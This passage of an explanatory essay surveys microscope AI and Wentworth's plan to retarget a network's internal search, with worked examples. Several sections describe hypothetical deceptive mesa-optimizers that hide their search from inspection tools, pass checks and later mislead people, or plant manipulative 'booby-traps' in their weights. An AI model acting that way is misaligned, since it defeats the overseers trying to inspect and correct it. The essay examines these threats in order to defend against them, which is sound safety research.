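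That reply makes the beings' strategy more plausible, but their program would still have to simulate a universe, and real networks have far too little computation for each prediction to do that. Hubinger also notes that the argument relies on an uncomputable limit, and that approximations computable in a reasonable time might be completely fine. He counts the scenario as a possible failure of outer alignment, because the trouble would come from achieving the training objective perfectly.

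A simpler version of the argument doesn't need the universal prior. David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines a civilisation that runs millions of simulations of each pivotal decision. Anyone facing such a decision might conclude that they are probably in a simulation and let the simulators' wishes influence their predictions. A trained model could in principle reason this way without simulating a universe, but it would have to be able to think about its own situation.

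In both versions, the simulators gain influence when people act on the model's predictions, which nobody does with microscope AI. To have any effect, the simulators would have to distort the model's internals in a way that misled the people reading them. This makes the malign prior the least worrying danger discussed here, at least for the networks people can actually build.

### A search that starts before the check finds it

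The same critic saw the malign prior as an extreme case of a more ordinary problem. A search for good predictors may find one with its own goals if that predictor uses computation more efficiently than the alternatives. In a neural network, such a predictor would be a mesa-optimizer.

A model could predict well and still have such goals. Readers of Wyeth's post discussed idealised predictors whose total error has a mathematical limit. A limit of 1,000 bits, for example, would still allow about 100 predictions that give the truth a probability of only 1 in 1,000. A model with its own goals could save those errors for the predictions that matter most to its goals.

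To be dangerous, the mesa-optimizer would need, besides a search, an objective that extends beyond the current prediction and enough knowledge to recognise that it is in training. If its objective concerned only the next word, it would have no reason to deceive anyone. Even with both, an offline model has few options. It could predict well so that gradient descent does not change its objective, and wait for somebody to give it more influence. The lack of actuators therefore protects people during training, but the finished model might still pass inspection and mislead them later.

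Hubinger wants developers to find optimisation early because a model that became deceptive between two inspections might start to hide what it was doing, making later inspections much less reliable. When discussing other proposals, he doubts that tools used only on a finished model would catch deception, and suggests making checks part of training.

Developers could guard against internal search during training by inspecting the network every few thousand steps, or by adding a penalty to the loss whenever their inspection tools detect a search. The penalty is riskier because it rewards any change that stops the tools from detecting the search, even one that only hides it. Halting training whenever the tools detect a search avoids rewarding such changes within a training run.

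But repeated halts can create a similar problem across runs. Suppose 90% of runs produce a mesa-optimizer, and the check catches 95% of them with no false alarms. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 clean ones and 45 with a mesa-optimizer would pass the check. Developers who restarted until a run passed would therefore have a 31% chance of ending up with a mesa-optimizer. After an alarm, they should change the data or the training method, because restarting with new random weights doesn't change those odds.

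### What people might take from the model

The model in Byrnes's bunker can still influence people in one way, because they eventually dig up the computer and study the model. He worried that an ambitious, misaligned system could leave manipulative "booby-traps" for them to find. In the hospital example, the network might contain a convincing but false account of why patients return that would lead doctors to adopt a harmful treatment.

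This would be hard for a model to arrange. It would have to anticipate that people would read it, and know roughly which tools they would use. It would also need some control over its own weights, but gradient descent sets those, and the model could influence them only through its predictions during training. Any deliberate errors would increase the loss that training is reducing. As a further defence, Gurkenglas suggested having the program that interprets the model examine it from a randomly chosen perspective, so that the model can't prepare for a particular one.

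People can also test what they read, as Goodfire's researchers did with fragment length and Alzheimer's. That test would probably have exposed a booby-trap in the form of a false claim about fragment length. Testing works less well if mistakes take decades to appear, or if people get a complicated design from the model's internals and can't fully check it before using it.

None of this helps if the knowledge is true and dangerous. A model trained on virus genomes might reveal which changes would make a virus spread more easily, even if the model has no goals and isn't deceptive. The people who run a microscope AI would have to control who can use it and what they publish, as with other sensitive research.

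### Where modelling ends and optimising begins

Developers who intend to halt at any sign of optimisation have to decide what counts as optimisation. Hubinger's difficult case is a world model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent?" If x is the agent's situation, a an action and u a measure of how much the agent values an outcome, the answer is

a* = argmaxₐ E[u | x, a]

A planner chooses the action with the highest expected value. A model that predicts the consequences of each action already supplies most of what this calculation needs. Anyone could turn such a model into a planner by adding a short program that queries it about every action and keeps the best. In this case the optimisation is outside the network, where people can see it and decide not to run it.

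A network that has to predict people's choices may learn to make the same calculations they do. To predict whether a patient will return, the hospital network may need to predict which treatment the doctors will choose. If the doctors compare the options and choose the one with the best expected result, the network could predict their choice well by making the same comparison. This would be optimisation even on the strict definition, but the objective would be the doctors', and the network would use the result only to make a forecast.

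A check that halted training here would reject a useful and perhaps harmless model. If developers relaxed the check to allow simulated planners, they might also let through a mesa-optimizer that looked like a simulated planner. They would need to determine both whether the network runs a search and what it does with the result.

Developers could avoid much of the problem by choosing data that contains no planners. ESM-2 and Evo 2 learned from protein and DNA sequences, and modelling people would help a network little in predicting those. Hubinger discusses a similar proposal, STEM AI, which trains a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. He suggests that this would make optimisation easier to prevent, because modelling an agent makes a network more likely to become agentic. The restriction seems well worth accepting for a model used to study proteins, but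 it would rule out a model meant to explain how patients or markets behave.

The network might also answer questions about the best action without a search. For example, AlphaZero's network outputs strong moves before the tree search begins. The network could be using heuristics, but researchers would need to understand it well to rule out an internal search.

For models that do contain a search, Hubinger discusses a weaker condition called myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how likely a word is to come next, rather than by the output's consequences. A myopic hospital network could compare treatments to predict what the doctors will do, but couldn't choose its forecast to influence them. Hubinger thinks myopia might be easier to verify than the absence of deception. Myopia also matches what Byrnes considers the most important feature of a microscope, that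 the model doesn't consider the effects of its outputs.

Verifying that a model is myopic would still be difficult, because even honest prediction involves looking ahead. As Byrnes points out, whether the next word after "I bought" is "a" or "an" depends on the word after that. A model might represent several possible later words either to predict this one correctly, if it is myopic, or to choose which text to bring about, if it is manipulative. Researchers couldn't tell which kind of model they had just by finding those representations.

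## Whether reading models can compete with using agents

Even if developers could train a microscope AI safely, they would still need a reason to choose it over an agent. A hospital could spend months studying a network to learn why patients are readmitted, or it could give an agent access to patient records and let it adjust treatments. If the agent gets better results sooner, few hospitals will choose to study the network instead.

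People argued about a similar choice before microscope AI existed. *Tool AI* recounts that Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, agreed in 2012 that agents were dangerous but thought nobody needed to build them. His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays a route but doesn't drive the car. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, replied that such tools would be hard to specify and make safe in several of the same ways as agents. A microscope is even more limited than Karnofsky's tools, because people don't even use its answers.

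### The cost of keeping people involved

The best-known case against tools comes from the writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only one part of it speeds up. If the model accounts for a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

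Suppose a decision takes ten minutes, five for the model and five for a person who checks its work. Removing the person would halve the time. If the model becomes 100 times faster, the decision takes 5.05 minutes with the person and three seconds without them, so the temptation to remove the person grows as models get faster.

People working with a program may also eventually add nothing to its performance. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by around 2007 teams were increasingly winning because the person on the other team made a mistake, sometimes a misclick.

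Microscope AI leaves more of the work to humans, since someone has to interpret the network before making any decision. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah conceded that agents would probably outcompete microscopes, citing Gwern's essay, which he mostly agrees with. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are deliberately making their systems agentic because users want it.

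But speed matters much less for some work. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, argues that building a factory or developing a drug requires many skills coordinated over time, and that merging the planning, decisions and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks. If a drug trial takes five years, an extra month spent studying a network lengthens the project by less than 2%. This is a good reason to keep people involved in large projects, but it doesn't favor microscopes in particular, because Drexler's scheme divides the roles without ruling out AI systems that act in some of them.

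### Whether agents also learn better

Gwern thinks agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because a system that can choose its data, its experiments and how long to think will learn more. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and a researcher wants to find the melting point to the nearest degree. She will need something like a thousand tests if she picks temperatures at random, but only ten if she always tests the middle of the remaining range, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

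His example from AI is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human games didn't contain.

He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and is then just a tool. The proof holds for the best possible agent, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It doesn't follow that the agent a company can afford to train this year will predict proteins better than a predictor trained for the same money.

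Many of the actions on Gwern's list, such as picking the next batch of images or setting the learning rate, also happen entirely within the training computer. A separate program could do these things for a predictive model without making the finished model an agent. Microscope AI can therefore have part of the advantage that agents have, but not the part that comes from experimenting on the world during training, unless it gives up the safety of a fixed dataset.

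Some researchers reply that agents and tools will specialise instead of competing. On this view, training on static data is the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence, and making an agent takes only a small addition to a large predictor. One estimate put the predictor's share of the computation behind GPT-3.5 at 99.9%. Developers have since devoted much more computation to reinforcement learning, so I wouldn't rely on that figure. Even if it still held, it would only show that powerful predictors will exist. Their owners could read them or turn them into agents, and turning them into agents is more tempting because it would take little extra computation.

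### Two measures of competitiveness

Hubinger considers two kinds of competitiveness. An approach is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training method without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do what people want advanced AI to do.

Microscope AI is fairly competitive on training, because companies already train powerful predictors. Nobody knows how much work it would take to extract the knowledge from these models, and the answer depends on the interpretability tools.

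Hubinger says the biggest open question about microscope AI may be whether it can perform as well as agents. A microscope can't control a robot's fingers, and it is no use for decisions too small to justify paying a person. But he thinks it could be enough if people mainly want advanced AI for a few important decisions, such as those in running a company or directing AI research. A firm that makes 12 such decisions a year, and has one employee study a model for a week before each, uses less than a quarter of that employee's time. A bank that screens a million payments a day can't have someone study a model before each one. Hubinger adds that customers and partners might pay extra to deal with a human decision-maker, and that people could use what they learn from a microscope to build other systems safely.

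Some of his examples now hold up better than others. AI research involves many small decisions, such as which experiment to run or which bug to fix, and agents can take these over. An executive often needs to know what a competitor is doing this month, but can't learn that from a model trained on last year's data. The argument works better for decisions that depend on stable facts, such as which disease mechanism a health ministry should fund research into.

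### Segerie's three possibilities

Segerie's objection is that microscopes would have little worth finding in them. He considers three places a piece of knowledge could be:

- It is already written down plainly somewhere, so people can look it up.
- It isn't written down anywhere, so someone has to experiment or think actively to find it. A model that did this would be an agent.
- It is a deep pattern in the training data, which gradient descent might find but people would struggle to read out of the network.

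He called this reasoning fuzzy and said he was quite uncertain about it, but it is the most useful way I know to think about what Microscope AI is for.

Looking things up is harder when the relevant facts are in different papers. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while another reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Nobody had connected them. A model trained on both groups might represent the connection even though no document states it. Segerie's point still mostly holds, because the easy way to get the connection from a language model is to ask it and then check the papers. Microscope AI would help only if people had some reason not to trust the answer.

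The second possibility is less of a contradiction than Segerie suggests. Discovery may need an agent, but that agent can be a person. Biologists can run gene-suppression experiments, train a predictor on the results, read the predictor, design better experiments and repeat. This is slower than letting a system choose its own experiments, for the reason the melting-point example shows, so the objection becomes one about speed.

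Segerie claims that deep patterns are too hard to read out of a model. The blood-fragment signal for Alzheimer's disease may be a counterexample, if it holds up. He also claims that a model able to discover such patterns by gradient descent alone, with no exploration, would probably be beyond the level of the mathematician Ramanujan and therefore too dangerous. That may be right for new mathematics, but it seems wrong for proteins or DNA, where a fairly small network can find patterns people miss because people can't read the data at all. Such a network is better than people at one narrow task and has no dangerous general ability.

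This argument is strong against reading a general language model to find new ideas, but much weaker against reading a model trained on data that no human can take in directly.

### A network larger than anyone's understanding of it

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, objects that a useful network will always be bigger than people's account of it. He says networks leak, meaning that many parts connect weakly to many others, and these weak connections matter to performance. Suppose the mechanisms researchers understand account for 90% of a network's performance, and 10,000 small connections contribute equally to the rest. Each contributes only a thousandth of a percent, so none is worth studying individually, but ignoring them all loses a tenth of the network's performance.

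This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rebuild the network from human understanding. The leftover connections hinder certifying a network as safe more than they hinder learning one fact from it, and the same is true of the machine concepts that Kim expects people never to learn.

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, offers two ways around the problem. (davidad is the researcher David Dalrymple.) The first is to let a program check the whole network for a specific property, whether or not a person understands the network. Take a tiny network that outputs ReLU(2x − 1), where x is a patient's test result between 0 and 1. Testing it on a thousand patients shows only what it does for those thousand. A checker can reason that 2x − 1 always lies between −1 and 1, so the output always lies between 0 and 1. If a dose of 1.5 would be dangerous, the network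 can never prescribe it, and nobody had to know why it chooses the doses it does.

Real networks are far harder to check. davidad hopes that capable AI systems could speed up the search for proofs without compromising their correctness, because a small verified program would check each one. The property also has to be stated in terms of a model of the world, and a proof about that model is only as reliable as the model, so davidad wants to require the property to hold in every one of a range of possible models. One commenter replied that finding a system that passes would be essentially the same as building and aligning a general AI, and that a powerful search would tend to find systems that exploit any gap in the theorem.

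A proof like this would establish that a system is safe to use. The system would still be acting, and the proof wouldn't teach anyone anything about patients. It would therefore serve microscope AI's goal of safety but not its goal of producing knowledge.

davidad's other suggestion is closer to a microscope. People would extract only the part of a learned world model that fits into human understanding, throw the rest away, and plan using what remains. He thinks this is feasible for world models but not for policies, the rules by which a system chooses its actions, since the best way to play Go may exceed anything people can understand even though the rules of Go are simple. Whether enough of the useful knowledge fits is a guess. He marked the 2022 draft as largely outdated in 2024, when he replaced it with a programme called Safeguarded AI.

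The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is also trying to do without human understanding. Its researchers want algorithms that use a network's weights to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, even if it has never failed in a test.

### Discoveries that come from outputs

By 2026 agents were doing research tasks, and AI companies were reporting discoveries in mathematics and biology that came from their models' ordinary outputs. Such announcements often leave it unclear how much people contributed, how many attempts failed and whether someone already knew the result. But two slightly older cases are documented well enough to show why reading a model's internals has trouble competing with using its outputs.

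In 2020 researchers at MIT trained a network on about 2,300 molecules to predict which ones stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, then used it to rank about 6,000 existing compounds. A high-ranking compound, which they named halicin, killed bacteria in the laboratory and treated infections in mice, though this doesn't show that it would work in people. The network was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and nobody needed to look inside it to use its predictions.

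AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an agent that writes programs, scores them automatically and improves the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. Anyone can check this by working through the algebra.

In both cases people could check the answer without knowing how the system had reached it. Microscopes would be more useful where answers are hard to check, but an interpretation of the network is often hard to check then too. Their clearest remaining advantage is explanation. A ranking of molecules doesn't show a chemist what the good ones have in common, and a chemist who knew that could design new ones.

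Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is pursuing a non-agentic alternative that, unlike microscope AI, does use the model's outputs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he and his colleagues wrote in 2025, describes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would propose theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities attached. It should be much quicker to use than a microscope because people could ask it questions directly, but they would have to trust that training had produced an honest predictor. They would also have to be careful what they asked. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for almost any goal may involve giving the AI itself a larger role, since it is one of its owner's most capable resources.

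Bengio's group also proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if the chance is too high. In that role it doesn't need to outcompete agents, because companies could sell the two together. Microscope AI has no comparable role alongside agents.

### When people might still choose a microscope

A developer could use a slower method without falling behind if its lead were at least as long as the delay. If agents would finish a project in 24 months and microscopes in 36, choosing microscopes would use up a 12-month lead. According to Hubinger's account of Olah's views, the largest AI coalition might stick with microscopes for quite some time if it had very good interpretability tools and a strong lead, perhaps until it learned how to align agents. Several companies now release comparable models within months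 of one another, so none of them obviously has a large enough lead.

Olah also hoped the field might change so that researchers earned credit for understanding models instead of beating benchmarks. He wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already know how to study complicated systems piece by piece, and he founded the journal *Distill* to publish such work. *Distill* went on indefinite hiatus in 2021. Interpretability has grown a great deal since then, but it has developed alongside agents rather than replacing them.

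Regulation could change the comparison. Aguirre (2023) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the combination of autonomy, generality and high intelligence distinguishes full general AI. A law aimed at that combination would not restrict a model that predicts protein sequences, but it could make an autonomous research agent expensive or illegal. Gwern grants that regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. A country that restricted agents would face that pressure from any country that didn't.

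A ban that worked only for a while might even backfire. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers restricting agents while promoting tools, and raises the concern that the improved tools would accelerate agents once somebody built them. Knowledge gained through microscopes could also accelerate agents, especially knowledge about how to design AI. A better understanding of proteins would help agents much less, and biology is also where microscopes would be most useful.

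## Retargeting the search: the plan step by step

Retargeting the search doesn't require anyone to give up agents, so a hospital that used it could still let an agent adjust treatments.

Wentworth proposed retargeting the search in August 2022, partly out of impatience with other alignment schemes. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he complains that people outline a complicated scheme, remark that it would work much better with great interpretability tools, and then go back to the scheme. He thought people with tools that good could skip the scheme and use the tools to align the AI directly.

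### Two assumptions and three steps

The plan assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the AI develops an internal concept of a target people would be willing to give it. Wentworth's candidates include human values, what the user intends, imitation of humans, and corrigibility, which roughly means cooperating with people who want to correct the system or shut it down. The plan also assumes that Hubinger and colleagues' argument for mesa-optimizers is right, and that training produces a search process that can work towards many different goals. Researchers dispute both assumptions.

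If both hold, developers would:

1. Find the model's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Connect the two, by rewiring the search or setting its input so that it plans for that concept.

Suppose training has left the hospital's agent with the goal of keeping the number of returning patients low, which it could achieve by turning them away. The network also has a concept of what a patient's doctor intends, because it needs one to read medical notes. Developers find where the search takes in its goal and put this concept there instead. The agent keeps its knowledge of medicine and scheduling but now uses it to pursue what the doctor intends.

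Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an outside summary of this line of research, describes the third step a little differently. Developers would find the components that act like a utility function, which scores how good an outcome is, and replace calls to them with calls to the user's values. In a tidy program, this would be the same as setting the goal, but if a network uses its goal in several places, developers would have to find and change each of those places.

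### What counts as a general-purpose search

Many readers of the proposal pictured a search as a process that generates complete plans and throws away the bad ones. They knew this was inefficient, so they doubted that training would produce it. Wentworth replied later that month with *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). He defined general-purpose search as any process that turns a fairly broad range of problems or goals into good plans, whatever happens inside it.

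The process doesn't have to solve every problem, because no efficient method could. The definition also covers only planning. Gathering information, updating a world model and carrying out the plan are separate abilities.

Wentworth's example is a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. The colleague did most jobs like these only once, so he can't have learned a separate method for each. He must have some way of planning that works for almost any goal.

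People don't usually plan by comparing complete plans, either. Someone who needs groceries in a busy week looks for a free hour first, because there are plenty of shops and choosing one can wait. Then she remembers that she'll have to take the frozen food straight home, so she picks an hour at the end of the day. Each step rules out many plans without examining them individually.

Dividing a problem into smaller ones can greatly reduce the number of candidates a planner has to check. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10²⁰ versions. If the planner can divide it into four separate problems of five steps each, there are only 400,000 candidates to check. Leon Lang, a commenter, asked whether solving the smaller problems still involves generating and discarding candidates. Wentworth agreed that this is fine once the problems are small, and said that most of the work is in making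 them small.

The smaller problems are often of the same kind as the original. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route finder can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from there to Seattle, using the same procedure for each part with a different start and end. This recursion is one of Wentworth's main reasons for expecting the goal to be an input, since a search that has to solve many subproblems must be able to accept many goals.

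Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, thought the definition was too broad. It seems to cover the standard formula for fitting a line to data, which takes in a problem and returns the best answer without comparing alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues would not count that formula as an optimizer. The breadth matters little for retargeting, though, because the plan needs a process whose goal people can change, and anyone can make the formula solve a different problem by giving it different data.

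### Heuristics from ignored constraints

An efficient search needs heuristics, and these tend to be specialised. For example, straight-line distance helps in choosing a road but not in moderating a debate. If every new goal needed new heuristics, changing the goal would leave the search without guidance.

Wentworth thinks a search can avoid this by generating heuristics as it needs them. The best-understood method is relaxation. The search ignores some of the problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the full problem. The shopper did this when she considered only her calendar. In a maze, a search can ignore the walls. The shortest path is then trivial to find, and its length is a rough estimate of the distance to the goal.

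He also argues that heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. For example, a person with little free time should check her calendar first, whether she is planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. The laws of physics, human laws and shortages of time and money constrain nearly everything people do, so a heuristic based on them remains useful when the goal changes.

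A search can also save time by storing solutions to problems that come up often. Many stored solutions, such as the quickest way to the airport, are useful for a wide range of goals. Others are useful for only one goal and can prevent retargeting from working.

### A maze with two goals

A small maze shows the difference. It has ten open cells, and the # signs are solid wall:

```
1 2 3 4 5 6 7
L # # S # # R
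```

A traveller starts at S and can move one cell up, down, left or right at each step. The goal is R, five steps away.

A*, pronounced "A star", is a standard search algorithm that gives each cell n it can reach a total:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start to cell n, and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the number of steps left to the goal. The algorithm repeatedly opens the cell with the lowest g(n) + h(n) and adds its neighbours to the list, until it opens the goal. The heuristic is the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cell and the goal.

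The search first opens S, with a total of 0 + 3 = 3, and then cell 4, with 1 + 4 = 5. It can now go right to cell 5, with 2 + 3 = 5, or left to cell 3, with 2 + 5 = 7. It goes right because that total is lower. Cells 6, 7 and R also have totals of 5, so the search opens them next and never opens a cell on the left. R is the sixth cell it opens.

When the goal changes to L, the heuristic doesn't need editing, because it takes the goal as an input and calculates new numbers from it. Cell 3 now has a total of 5 and cell 5 has a total of 7, so the search goes left and opens L as its sixth cell.

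Suppose instead that the system had always been asked to reach R, and had stored a table of each cell's true distance from R. This table is an excellent heuristic for R. In a maze with dead ends it would avoid all of them, whereas a heuristic that ignores walls might not. But changing the goal to L doesn't change the table. The totals for a search that is now looking for L are:

| Cell | Total with distance to L, ignoring walls | Total with stored distance to R |
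|---|---|---|
| S | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 7 = 11 |
| L | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 8 = 13 |
| 5 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 6 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 7 | 4 + 7 = 11 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| R | 5 + 6 = 11 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

With the stored table, the search opens S, 4, 5, 6, 7 and R before any cell on the left. If the system has time to open only six cells, which was always enough to reach R, it stops at the old goal without finding a route to the new one.

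Given more time, it would find the shortest route to L, though L would be the tenth and last cell it found. In this maze the stale table only slows the search, but in a large maze with many branches near R, the search could take far more time than the system has. A system that didn't search, and always stepped to the neighbour with the lowest stored number, would do worse. It would walk to R whatever goal anyone set, because no part of it uses the goal.

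Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He wrote that if an AI ran A*, developers would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and that it was really unclear how. Wentworth answered that relaxation produces the new heuristic automatically. The maze shows that each is right about a different kind of system. Another commenter pointed out that if someone retargeted the chess engine Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible, its endgame tables would be useless, because they store results under the normal rules for winning.

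Developers would therefore need to know where a network stores its goal and check whether the knowledge that guides the search still depends on the old goal.

### The outermost call

In programming, to "call" a procedure is to run it with particular inputs. During its first call, which has the goal Seattle, the route finder calls itself with the goal Sacramento. A capable agent might make thousands of such inner calls during one task.

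Shah wondered how retargeting could work in a system like this. Some part of the AI must be constantly choosing new goals for the search, and he asked whether Wentworth meant to replace that part with a fixed concept. Wentworth replied that he would change only the outermost call, whose goal all the others serve. The search would still set its own subgoals while working on the goal people had chosen.

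In the maze, a recursive search could divide the trip from S to L into a trip from S to cell 1 and another from cell 1 to L. If developers overwrote the goal of every call with L, the first part would become a trip from S to L, which is the original problem. The search would divide it again, get the same problem back, and never finish. In the hospital, the same change would replace an agent's goal of booking a scanner with "do what the doctor intends", so the agent could never get to finding a free slot.

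Changing only an inner call would not be enough. The agent might book the wrong scanner, notice that its plan had failed and try again, still pursuing its old goal.

This makes the second step harder. If a network uses the same machinery for every call, finding that machinery doesn't reveal which goal is outermost. Developers would also have to trace where the outermost goal comes from, or find what distinguishes it from the subgoals.

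Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly have this structure and saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail in it, though he wasn't clear where its concepts would be. He also asked whether someone who fully understood the brain and could edit it would be able to retarget an adult human, and he expected the answer to be no. Wentworth thought it would basically work, but that the person would be quite different from a normal human because they would pursue one goal single-mindedly. People accept new tasks easily, which suggests that their inner calls are flexible, but it is less clear that they have a single outermost goal to replace.

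### Writing the goal, and rewriting it

Wentworth expects the first step to be more like writing the target in the model's own concept language than choosing an item from a list of its concepts. The model may have no single concept for "what the doctor would want if she had seen the latest test results", but it may have concepts for the doctor, her wishes and the test, and a way to combine them.

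In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth describes this as a two-sided translation problem. Researchers need to know which structures in the network carry its concepts, and they need an accurate way to represent the human concepts those structures should match. Ideally, the human concepts would be represented mathematically, because he thinks ordinary language is too imprecise for robust engineering.

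He imagines first writing the goal with an editing method like ROME, but expects this to be unreliable. He thinks researchers keep choosing a convenient unit, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and assuming that the network stores its concepts in those units. When the units turn out to be polysemantic, he takes this as a sign that the researchers chose the wrong ones, not that the network is hopelessly complicated. He thinks they should find out which units the network actually uses, since a goal written in the wrong units could include things nobody intended.

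Wentworth would also retarget the model regularly during training, even while its search is only partly formed. Otherwise the model might become capable and misaligned before developers first changed its goal. A single edit also might not last, because training continues to adjust the weights. The network's concepts could shift, and if the training reward favours the old goal, gradient descent could restore it between edits.

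### What the plan would solve

Wentworth claims that retargeting completely eliminates the inner alignment problem. He thinks some other schemes only move the hard part from one black box to another. He also likes the plan's simplicity. It doesn't involve several AI systems checking one another, and most of the ways it could fail are obvious.

The claim holds only if the edit works. If developers misidentified the search or missed a second copy of the goal, the model would still be misaligned, and they might think they had fixed it. Wentworth openly assumes excellent tools, which moves much of the difficulty into interpretability.

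Wentworth calls the plan a good baseline, but because outer alignment remains unsolved, he doesn't consider it robust enough to try on a superintelligence. He expects that aiming such a system at a slightly wrong target would be catastrophic. He would like a target that fails gracefully, so that a system with a slightly wrong goal would still let people correct it.

How much error is too much depends on where the error is. *The Plan − 2023 Version* points out that an approximate objective is harmless if it is approximately right everywhere. Let u be what people want and û the target they manage to write, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If the search picks the plan a with the highest û, and a* is the plan that is truly best, then

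u(a) ≥ û(a) − ε ≥ û(a*) − ε ≥ u(a*) − 2ε

If the target's score for every treatment plan is within two points of the true value on a 100-point scale, the chosen plan is at most four points worse than the best one. But if the target is exact for 999 plans in 1,000 and gives the last one a false score of 100, the search is likely to choose that plan, however bad it is, because it looks for the highest score. Wentworth's example is a Soviet factory that is judged by the number of nails it makes, so it makes huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

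The target also has to remain meaningful as the AI's understanding of the world changes. If the hospital's agent comes to think about disease in a new way, the concepts people used to write its goal may no longer match any that it uses. Wentworth wants the AI to be competent enough to carry its goal over to the new concepts, even though greater competence makes a wrong target more dangerous.

### If the assumptions fail

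Wentworth has two replies to people who doubt his assumptions. The first is that many other schemes would also be at risk if the assumptions were false. If networks don't share human concepts, interpretability in general may not work, and many schemes depend on it. This reply applies mainly to the assumption about concepts, and less to the assumption that the model contains a retargetable search. Shah prefers some of the more complicated schemes partly because they don't need such a search.

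Wentworth's other reply is that a system without such a search may not be very dangerous. He suggests that dangerous intelligence might require the ability to plan for a wide range of goals, in which case a network without that ability couldn't pose the worst risks.

The maze suggests some caution here. The system that follows stored distances can't be retargeted, but it reaches R perfectly every time. A network with enough such knowledge could pursue one harmful goal very effectively, and retargeting couldn't change that goal. It would still be less dangerous in one respect, because it would struggle in situations its stored knowledge didn't cover. If someone built a new wall across the corridor, the stored distances would be wrong, while a search with information about the wall would look for a way around it.

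### Changes since 2022

Wentworth changed his approach to choosing a target in *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022), the first of his yearly research updates after the proposal. He now thought people should find out by experiment which targets a model can naturally express, then choose among those. He had already guessed that user intention or imitation of humans would be easier to express than human values. When a commenter argued for making the AI do what its user means, he largely agreed but said it was still unclear how safe that target would be.

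The 2023 version describes retargeting as the last stage of a "median happy trajectory". Researchers would first clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, then use that understanding to build reliable interpretability tools, and only then look for a target and retarget the search. Wentworth still treats the existence of a general-purpose search as an assumption. If the assumption proves false, he expects the improved tools to be useful for other purposes.

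The plan has barely changed since. *The Plan − 2025 Update*, which Wentworth published on 31 December 2025, still ends with retargeting the search. He calls it a median plan among many possible ones, and tries to work on obstacles that most of them share. In practice, he studies natural abstraction, which is mainly relevant to finding the target concept. He reports some mathematical progress, but describes the next stage as "wide open". Shallow Review estimates that the whole natural abstractions agenda has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

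## The dispute over whether training produces a search that accepts any goal

Retargeting works only if training produces a search that would accept a goal people chose. Wentworth lists this as one of his two assumptions in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Shah replied in the comments that the assumption would probably be false in the systems people care about. Neither could settle the question by pointing to the internals of a capable network, so they argued from how training works and how much computation a search needs.

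### Why a general search might emerge

Wentworth's main argument relies on varied tasks and training's tendency to find compact methods. The fewer of a network's weights a method needs, the more of the possible settings contain it, because the other weights can take almost any value without breaking it. Suppose a network has 20 weights that can each be 0 or 1. A method that fixes ten of them works in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, while a method that fixes 15 works in only 32. Training that starts from random weights is more likely to find the first. If a network faces many kinds of problem, a single method that handles them all would probably fix fewer weights than a separate method for each.

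This explains why a search might be general, but not why it would accept different goals when training often rewards the same thing throughout. Wentworth argues that a recursive search, which calls itself on subproblems, has to accept new goals even if the system as a whole has only ever had one.

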